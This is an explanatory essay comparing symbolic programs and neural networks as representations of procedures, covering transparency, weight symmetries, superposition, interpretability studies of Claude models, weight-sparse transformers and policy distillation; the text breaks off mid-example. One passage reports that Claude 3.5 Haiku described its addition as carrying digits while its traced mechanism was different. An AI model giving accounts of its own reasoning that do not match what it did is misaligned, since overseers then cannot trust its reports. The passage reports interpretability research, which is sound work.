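# Neural Networks and Symbolic Programs as Representations of Procedures: Transparency, Cost, Robustness and Auditing

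## The same procedure as a program and as a network

A procedure is a fixed way of getting from an input to an output, such as the school method for long division. A computer can represent a procedure as a symbolic program or as a neural network. A symbolic program is a list of discrete instructions over variables, with rules that fix what each instruction does. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple numerical units, and what it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. People usually write programs line by line, but an automatic process called training sets the weights of a large network by adjusting them until the outputs are good enough.

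For decades, some people have favoured programs, usually because a person can read them, while others have favoured networks, citing their ability to learn and their likeness to brains. Much of this is hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to compare the two using a procedure small enough to write out in full both ways. Adding two binary numbers is a good choice because it needs memory, but very little.

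### Binary addition as a program

A binary number uses only the digits 0 and 1, and each place is worth twice the place to its right. To add two of them by hand, start at the lowest place, add the two digits there together with any carry from the place before, write down one digit and carry the other. Call the two digits a and b and the incoming carry c. The sum bit is a xor b xor c, which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The new carry is the majority of a, b and c, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. In the programming language Python:

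```python
def add(x, y):              # two lists of bits, lowest place first
    c = 0
    out = []
    for a, b in zip(x, y):
        s = a ^ b ^ c                       # xor
        c = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c)     # majority
        out.append(s)
    return out + [c]
```

Adding 3 and 6 in binary means adding 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, written with the lowest place first. The first place gives a sum bit of 1 and no carry. The second has two ones, so it gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third has a single one plus the carry, so it also gives 0 and a carry of 1. The last carry becomes the top digit, and the result 1, 0, 0, 1 is 9.

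The adder keeps only the variable c from one place to the next. It is therefore a finite-state machine, a procedure with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Its two states are "carry" and "no carry".

### Binary addition as a network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as its memory between steps. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write the general form as two functions:

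h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

The function f takes the old hidden state and the current input and returns the new hidden state. The function g turns the hidden state into an output. For the adder, the input at each step is the pair of digits a and b, and the hidden state has to include the carry. (In this exact form the sum bit must pass through the hidden state too. The network below sends it straight out, which makes no difference to the answer.)

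A person can choose suitable weights by hand. The one ingredient beyond adding and multiplying is relu, short for "rectified linear unit", which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into 0. Let t = a + b + c. Then:

new carry = relu(t − 1) − relu(t − 2)

sum bit = t − 2 × new carry

The inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, so t can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Four rows therefore cover every case.

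| t | relu(t − 1) | relu(t − 2) | New carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns match xor and majority in every row, and side by side they give t in binary (00, 01, 10, 11).

The network version is a recurrent cell with three inner units. Each unit adds a, b and c with a weight of 1, adds a constant (0 for the first unit, −1 for the second, −2 for the third) and applies relu. The new carry is the sum of the three units' outputs with weights 0, 1 and −1, and the sum bit is their sum with weights 1, −2 and 2. These eighteen weights and constants define the whole procedure.

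The program and the cell agree on all bits, but the cell also gives answers for inputs that are not bits. Suppose a small error in the hidden state makes the carry 0.9 instead of 1. If a and b are both 1, then t is 2.9 and the new carry is exactly 1, which removes the error. If only one of them is 1, then t is 1.9 and the new carry is 0.9, so the error passes to the next place. The program has no in-between values. Michaud and colleagues describe this as the greatest difference between a network and a program for the same finite-state machine, calling the network "fuzzy and continuous" and the program "precise and discrete".

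### How networks get their weights

Because the network is continuous, a computer can find its weights by gradient descent. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and scores its mistakes with a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For an RNN, the standard way to calculate these effects is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which sends error signals backward through all the earlier time steps. Michaud and colleagues trained small RNNs in this general way on binary addition and other short tasks, using 10,000 or 20,000 training steps of 4,096 examples each. They also automatically recovered a working adder program from the trained network.

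Gradient descent does not work on the Python version, because one cannot change an xor slightly towards an "and" and see whether the answer improves. Finding a program from examples requires program search instead, which tries candidate programs, often with a learned model to suggest promising ones.

Current language models use a network design called the transformer, which keeps a list of numbers for every position in its input instead of passing a hidden state from step to step. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant other positions are to a given one and mixes in their numbers accordingly. A transformer that adds two numbers can therefore use all the lower digits directly to determine whether there is a carry, whereas the RNN has to pass the carry up one place at a time. Gradient descent sets the transformer's weights too.

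### What each form can compute

An RNN can copy any finite-state machine exactly. The hidden state has one unit for each state of the machine, with the current state's unit at 1 and the rest at 0, and the input symbols are coded the same way. For every pair of a state and a symbol, a pair unit computes relu(state unit + symbol unit − 1). This unit is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so exactly one pair unit is on at each step. Each pair unit connects, with a weight of 1, to the units for the next state and the output that the machine's table gives for that pair. For the adder, this construction needs eight pair units (two carry states times four digit pairs), while the hand-built cell uses three.

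Conversely, a table can exactly describe any RNN that runs on a computer, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and the RNN therefore has finitely many possible hidden states. The table may be far too big for anyone to write down.

Neither camp disputed this, even when they were arguing most fiercely. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on networks as models of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn quote and accept a statement by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading advocates of networks, that "one can make an arbitrary computational machine out of linear threshold units". (A linear threshold unit switches on when its weighted input passes a set level.)

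Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks that an RNN could in principle solve, but still had to drop those on which training never reached perfect accuracy.

So the two differ in form, but the boundary between the forms is hard to draw. In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, a survey of systems that mix the two, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) call a function symbolic if someone has written it in symbols or specified in symbols at least part of what it should do. They define a neural component as a differentiable black box with adjustable parameters and no specification given in advance. By that test the hand-built cell is symbolic, even though it consists only of weights and relu, because the addition table specifies what it must do. An RNN that learned to add from examples would count as neural. The classification therefore depends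 as much on how a function was produced as on the arithmetic it performs.

### Three senses of transparency

People who call programs transparent and networks opaque often don't say what they mean by those words. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three senses of transparency and argued that people should settle on one definition of interpretability before making any claim about how interpretable a model is.

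A model is simulatable, or transparent as a whole, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a decision tree (a branching series of questions) may have a huge number of nodes while any single case passes through only a few, so one prediction is easy to follow but the whole tree is not.

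A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, however simple its structure. Lipton warns that a part can seem clearer than it is. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

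Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. Later work has not always kept this meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts all three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open. The change matters for networks because publishing the weights opens every multiplication to inspection but does not guarantee that training will succeed.

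Both forms of the adder do well on the first two senses of transparency. A patient person can work through the cell's eighteen numbers on paper, and each inner unit has a plain meaning: the count of ones, the excess over one, and the excess over two. The hand-written program has no advantage on the third sense, because a human wrote it and Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. So weights do not in themselves make a procedure opaque. Lipton also argues that long rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a fairly compact network. His argument is based on size, and he does not test it on readers.

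### The symbolic–connectionist dispute

The older debate between symbolic AI and connectionism was about minds as well as machines. Symbolic AI builds intelligence out of rules and structured expressions, while connectionism tries to explain it with networks of simple units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for symbolic systems is based on what they call systematicity. Anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". A symbolic system uses one rule for both inferences because both expressions have the same structure. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, each expression is a separate node with no internal structure, so a network could make one inference but not the other. People do not have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that being able to build networks without these gaps is not enough, because a theory must also include a mechanism that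 prevents them. They conclude that networks are at best an account of how a brain implements a symbolic system.

The adder shows both the strength of this argument and a limit to it. A network with separate weights for every place could add correctly at the third digit and fail at the seventh. An RNN reuses the same weights at every place, which is the sort of mechanism they ask for, at least for this kind of regularity. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied more broadly that connectionists had tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

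According to Paul Smolensky, a connectionist whose 1988 work Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, networks differ from symbolic theories in using finer-grained representations. A network typically uses many "sub-symbols" for a thing that a symbolic theory represents with one symbol. This is usually called distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The carry in the hand-built cell is a single number, so it is not distributed, but it may well be in a trained network.

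Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought it was a mistake to choose between symbolic programs and neural networks. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in AI Magazine in 1991), he bluntly described the faults of both and argued that hard problems need several representations at once, each making up for the weaknesses of the others. Much of the later debate is about four claims, most of which already appear in these texts.

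Both networks and symbolic programs can be hard to read, though programs are commonly considered easier. Minsky called opacity the most serious limitation of networks, because nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its coefficients, and he expected the problem to grow as representations became more distributed. He found the same fault in symbolic systems that use large expressions whose individual terms mean little. For example, he rewrites long strings of "and" and "or" over four variables as S(1), S(2) and S(3), where the number is how many variables are true. The majority rule in the Python program is a similar string, and the count t = a + b + c makes it easier to understand, so the network's version is arguably clearer in this small case. Minsky also notes that as a rule system grows, each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected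 ways. Chaudhuri and colleagues nevertheless write that programs with symbolic parts are commonly easier to interpret and verify than networks. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons* (2026) describes early symbolic systems as traceable but brittle and deep networks as accurate but opaque. It reviews 273 studies of symbolic explanation for deep networks and reports that studies with human subjects are scarce, so there is limited evidence about what people find readable.

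Another claim is that networks are wasteful. Minsky complained that even well-informed people forget how "computationally massive" a fully connected network is, and compared it with the few hundred rules of a typical successful expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules). This comparison is weak evidence because the two usually did different jobs. On the same job, the difference in computation can be modest. For each digit, the hand-built cell takes fifteen multiplications and some additions, while the Python program takes seven logical operations.

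Fodor and Pylyshyn list resistance to damage among the popular arguments for connectionism. According to this argument, brain damage usually worsens performance gradually, which is called graceful degradation, while conventional computers are acutely sensitive to faults. They reply that resistance to damage is a property of the hardware, so a symbolic system running on something like a brain could have it too. Some networks also lack this resistance. If the unit relu(t − 2) is removed from the hand-built cell, an input of three ones produces a carry of 2 and a sum bit of −1.

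The last claim is that networks learn in something like the way brains do. Connectionists argued for this from timing, as Fodor and Pylyshyn also report. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognise a word in well under a second, so a brain working one step at a time could fit in only about a hundred steps, while programs of the day might need thousands or millions. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that absolute speed is also a matter of implementation. The argument is also about how brains run a procedure, and doesn't show how they learn one. A network that learns by BPTT has to keep a record of every earlier step and send error signals back through all of them, and the resemblance between its units and neurons is not evidence that a brain can do this.

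## Why trained weights are hard to read

The adder in the last section is easy to read because a person chose its weights. When weights come from training, they can look like random decimals even if the network adds perfectly. This opacity has at least four causes, and some are much easier to remove than others.

### Many sets of weights for one procedure

Suppose the adder keeps two numbers in its hidden state, the carry c and the latest sum bit s, as the general RNN form requires. The three inner units still compute relu(t), relu(t − 1) and relu(t − 2), where t = a + b + c. They do not use s, and the output copies s.

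Now let the cell store two mixtures of c and s instead:

p = 1.5c + 0.7s

q = 2c + 1.6s

The mixtures p and q keep all the information, because c and s can be recovered from them as c = 1.6p − 0.7q and s = −2p + 1.5q. The weights into and out of the hidden state have to change to match.

| Connection | Readable cell | Disguised cell |
|---|---|---|
| From the hidden state to each inner unit | 1, 0 | 1.6, −0.7 |
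| From the inner units to the first stored number | 0, 1, −1 | 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 |
| From the inner units to the second stored number | 1, −2, 2 | 1.6, −1.2, 1.2 |
| From the hidden state to the output | 0, 1 | −2, 1.5 |

To add 3 and 6, the disguised cell starts from a hidden state of (0, 0). The lowest digits, 1 and 0, set the inner units to 1, 0 and 0, so the state becomes (0.7, 1.6) and the output is −2 × 0.7 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 1. At the next place, the inner units compute a carry of 1.6 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 1.6 = 0. Both digits are 1, so t is 2, the state becomes (1.5, 2) and the output is 0. At the third place, the carry is 1.6 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 2 = 1, so t is again 2 and the output is again 0. The remaining carry gives the last digit, and the answer is 1, 0, 0, 1, or 9, as before. Apart from rounding, the two cells agree on every input, but a reader would not guess from the weights 1.6 and −0.7 that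 they compute the carry.

The disguise multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A and multiplies the weights applied to it by the inverse of A. Any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) works, so infinitely many cells add in exactly the same way. When an RNN's update has the simple form Wh + Vx + b, the new weights are AWA⁻¹, AV and Ab. Michaud and colleagues think their trained RNNs look random because of this freedom, since starting from random weights in effect picks a random A. When they plotted 10,000 hidden states from a network trained on binary addition, the points fell into four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, one for each combination of carry and sum bit. The disguised cell's four states, (0, 0), (0.7, 1.6), (1.5, 2) and (2.2, 3.6), also form a parallelogram. To remove the disguise, their software changes the coordinates until the stored numbers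 affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

This freedom has limits. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes to the weights, called symmetries, that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Between two purely linear steps, one can apply any invertible matrix after the first step and undo it in the second. With relu units, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. One cannot mix the inputs of different units, because relu(1) + relu(−1) is 1 while relu(1 − 1) is 0. It therefore makes more sense to try to read individual relu units than individual numbers in a hidden state.

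Language models have a similar freedom on a much larger scale. Each layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers at every position, called the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can rotate this whole list without changing the model's output, because the first weights of each block can cancel the rotation before the nonlinear step and the last weights can restore it. The common normalisation step RMSNorm only rescales the list by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't affect. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average, which a rotation can change, but engineers can move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models in this way so that they can run on four-bit numbers.

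Different query and key weights can produce the same attention. Attention compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another, and an invertible matrix can transform all the queries without changing the comparison if a compensating matrix transforms all the keys. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) points out that these transformations don't change the product of the query and key weights, so a reader can study the product and ignore the arbitrary part. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which limits the transformations to one rotation and one rescaling within each pair of coordinates.

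A programmer could disguise the Python adder in the same way, by storing p and q and computing c at each step. Nobody would do this by accident, because people choose variables that mean something to them, but nothing in training favors c and s over p and q.

### More features than dimensions

In the disguised cell, the carry affects both p and q, and each depends on both bits. This is a small distributed representation, but a change of coordinates undoes it. Superposition is harder to undo. In superposition, a network represents more features (things it keeps track of, such as "this text is in French") than it has numbers to store them in.

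Three features can share two numbers. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a set of features as the sum of their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored pair and that feature's arrow, then applying relu. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, which relu turns into 0.

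| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature can be recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are mostly absent, as they are in text, where few passages involve French, tax law and knitting at once. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with every pair nearly at right angles, so the interference between any two features can be small.

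The first stored number rises for A and falls for both B and C, so it has no single meaning. Researchers call units like this polysemantic. Rotating the plane doesn't help, because two axes can't line up with three arrows. The reader needs a longer list with a separate entry for each feature. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such a list for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. The replacement takes the model's attention patterns as given. It also doesn't fully match the original, so the researchers add "error nodes", which they can't interpret, to make up the difference.

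That superposition causes polysemantic units is still a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues say only that it is thought to be part of the reason.

### How a language model adds

Even when the features are readable, the procedure may be unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel calculations. One is approximate, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the final digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

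The school method needs a carry to decide between 85 and 95. The network seems to use the rough total instead, so anyone searching its weights for a carry bit would be looking for the wrong thing.

When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process, so there is no reason for its explanation to match its method. A comment in a program can also be misleading, but a reader can check it against the code.

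The feature that serves as the table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't pose an arithmetic question. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, apparently because the model adds the volume number to a founding date around 1960. Swapping in the entry for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to it. In a table of astronomical observations, the same feature helps predict when a measurement will end. A programmer might compare it to a subroutine with many callers, but without a list of the callers it is hard to say what the feature is for.

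This account comes from successful cases in one model. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Researchers had already found unfamiliar algorithms in much smaller networks. In 2022 and 2023, several groups studied how networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 is 2. In the best-known case, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a small transformer turned the numbers into angles and added them by rotation. Michaud and colleagues describe such work as case-by-case manual inspection that produced pseudocode at best.

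### Size

Suppose someone solved all these problems and every weight had a clear meaning. At one weight per second, without breaks, a person would still need about 32 years to read a billion of them. Reading only the parts involved in one behaviour helps less than one might hope. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that one earlier method, which used features like those above, could explain a model's behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular job.)

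Programs obviously have this problem too, as Lipton argued for long rule lists.

### Networks trained to be readable

Most interpretability research starts with a trained network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train networks that would be easier to understand, by forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero.

Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also made about three quarters of the activations zero.

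The adder in the table above suggests why this should help. Its readable cell has 9 nonzero weights and its disguised cell has 14, so a limit on nonzero weights favours the readable coordinates, and most ways of mixing the hidden state exceed the limit. Sparsity also makes a network less likely to spread one concept over many units, because each unit has so few connections.

To test readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. Among models that predicted equally well, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, dense ones. Removing just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

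One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its method is close to what a programmer would write. One unit detects any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

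Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If so, the model should make mistakes on long text, because two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 0.01 over 200. The full model did fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Long nested lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too. These results are better evidence that the circuit has been understood than a tidy diagram is, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had built into the test.

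Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

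The readability also has limits. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chose them for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Some units still have several functions. Freezing units at their average value is an imperfect test of faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches what the network computes.

They also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one, by training translators between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar edit for a task about colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

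*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested whether single weights have explanations of their own, using OpenAI's sparse model, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines whether sparsity itself changes what researchers conclude about a circuit, by training three networks from different random starts at every level of sparsity. Neither paper removes the obstacle of scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights and the extra computation as open problems.

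### How much of a model's state fits into words

Another approach is to leave the large model unchanged and look for the parts of its internal state that correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

The lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position or a later one. For a layer ℓ with state h_ℓ, this effect is a matrix of derivatives, and averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ. The lens then scores every token in the model's vocabulary:

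scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the model's usual conversion from internal state to token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the ones that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. In a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

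Only a small part of the model's internal state can be expressed in words. About 25 directions that correspond to tokens are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Much of the rest appears to be grammar and bookkeeping.

The share is much larger for some tasks when measured by its effect on the model's output. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and replaced one of the two parts with the matching part from a different concept. Replacing the part the lens could express moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Suppressing the token directions throughout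 the middle layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to almost zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. In another experiment, replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed which language the model named when asked about a passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

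The lens also picks up intermediate results in arithmetic. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 in later layers and finally 49. A longer calculation can therefore follow the textbook order even if the model doesn't do each addition the textbook way. However, swapping number words often failed, which may mean the model handles small numbers in a form the lens can't express.

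The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the 10% figure includes only what this tool can detect, and a better one might find more. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model. This starts to check the method beyond Claude but doesn't test the main figures.

### Accidents of the format and demands of the task

The difficulty caused by weight symmetry is accidental, because addition doesn't require storing p and q, and a change of coordinates makes the weights easier to read without changing any answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel method for 36 + 59 is also partly accidental, since a few lines of code can add correctly. But the model learned to predict all kinds of text, and a component that also helps with journal dates and astronomical tables may suit that broader task better than a simple addition routine.

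Superposition looks more like a way of saving computation. A wider network with fewer connections can keep its concepts further apart, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That figure partly reflects current training methods, which Gao and colleagues think they can improve. They also suspect that a little superposition may be useful in itself, in which case some would remain even with ample computation.

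Size depends most on the task. A language model has to store an enormous number of facts and patterns of usage, and a program that did the same work presumably would too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a similar worry, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too long to be useful to people. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good reason to expect progress on experiments, since researchers can inspect and change any number in a network, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanation would be short enough to read.

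## What readers gain from explicit programs, at small and large scale

A programmer chooses a procedure's variables and usually names them, so the reader doesn't have to separate them from arbitrary mixtures like those in trained weights. In principle, the reader can trace a run line by line, read one part without the others, or change one line and predict the effect.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, used automatic search to find a program that schedules jobs in a factory. It is short enough to try all of this on:

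```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use LOR
else:
    use SPT
```

At each step, the program picks one of three rules of thumb that factories already use, which give priority to the job with the most work remaining (MWR), the fewest operations remaining (LOR) or the shortest processing time (SPT). The other abbreviations stand for measurements of the factory's current state, such as the share of machines that are free (AM).

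Tracing a decision takes only arithmetic. If all five measurements are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program picks MWR. If ST then rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to about −0.5 and the second is about 0.6, so the program picks LOR. Anyone who knows the LOR rule can understand that line without reading the others. Replacing SPT in the last line with another rule changes the choice only when neither sum is above zero. Such a contained change is much harder to make in a network like Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the feature that helps add 6 and 9 also helps predict the year of a journal volume.

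The consequences of an edit are harder to predict. Raising 1.00 to 2.00 makes the program choose MWR in more situations, but someone would have to run a simulation to find out whether the factory finishes sooner. It also isn't obvious why ST should count against one rule and in favour of another. Hu and colleagues describe their programs as easier to understand, verify and edit than networks, but the benchmarks they report measure schedule quality.

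### Forty thousand small policies

The largest comparison of readable and less readable forms on the same tasks also used no human readers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Their 16 tasks included balancing a pole, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. The Atari policies received the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, so they did not have to recognise the objects themselves, which is hard.

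They started with neural networks that other researchers had trained to do these tasks well, and distilled them into simpler policies. In the usual version of their method, the expert network plays first, and the computer records each situation and the expert's action, then fits a simple "student" policy to these records. Next the student plays, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches, and the computer fits the student again. This worked better than copying only the expert's own games, probably because a student that makes mistakes reaches situations the expert never does.

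The students came in four forms. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action. A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each branch, while an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of inputs. The fourth form was a small ReLU network. Across all sizes, tasks and repetitions, there were roughly 40,000 policies.

To compare them fairly, the researchers "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in order and no loops or array operations. For example, one linear policy drives an underpowered car out of a valley:

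```python
y0 =  0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575     # push left
y1 = -0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1] - 0.63      # don't push
y2 = -0.763*s[0] +  8.237*s[1] + 0.054     # push right
```

s[0] is the car's position and s[1] its velocity, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car moving right at 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. In both cases it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up the speed needed to climb out. The reader has to work this out from the scores because it isn't written in any line of the program.

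Kohler and colleagues then scored each program in two ways, based on Lipton's distinction between following one prediction and reading a whole model. They used the time the computer takes to choose an action to represent the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. Unfolding was necessary because without it, policies of the same form got almost the same scores even when one had many more parameters than another.

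No form was best across all tasks and measures. Trees were easier to read than networks by the time measure, because each decision follows only one path through a tree, but by the size measure a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network gave the best trade-off between reward and readability by either measure on LunarLander, a task about landing a spacecraft, while a tree did so on Pong.

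Making policies more readable did not always reduce their reward. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without scoring worse, and only the simpler policies solved Pong. The researchers suggest that simplicity can guard against overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data. However, the students usually matched their experts only on the easiest group of tasks. They fell short on average on the robots and Atari games, and none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input numbers. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for the time score and 36% for the size score.

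The main weakness of these scores is their uncertain link to how easily people understand a program. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures are sound because they agree with earlier user studies, which found that people understand trees more easily than equations, but only the time measure favours trees. The size measure sometimes favours networks, which the researchers take as support for Lipton's untested argument about compact networks and deep trees. People also find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, although a processor does both about equally easily. Replacing every variable name with a random string of the same length would make a program much harder to read without changing either score.

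### What people can work out from a program

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested this on people. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. Their title refers to a standard the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. An "ultra-strong" learning system must be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than by studying the training examples alone.

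In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read four short programs about family relationships. All of them had taken at least one course in Prolog, the logic programming language that the programs used. In plainer notation than Prolog's, one of the programs was:

```
A is p of B   if  A is p1 of B
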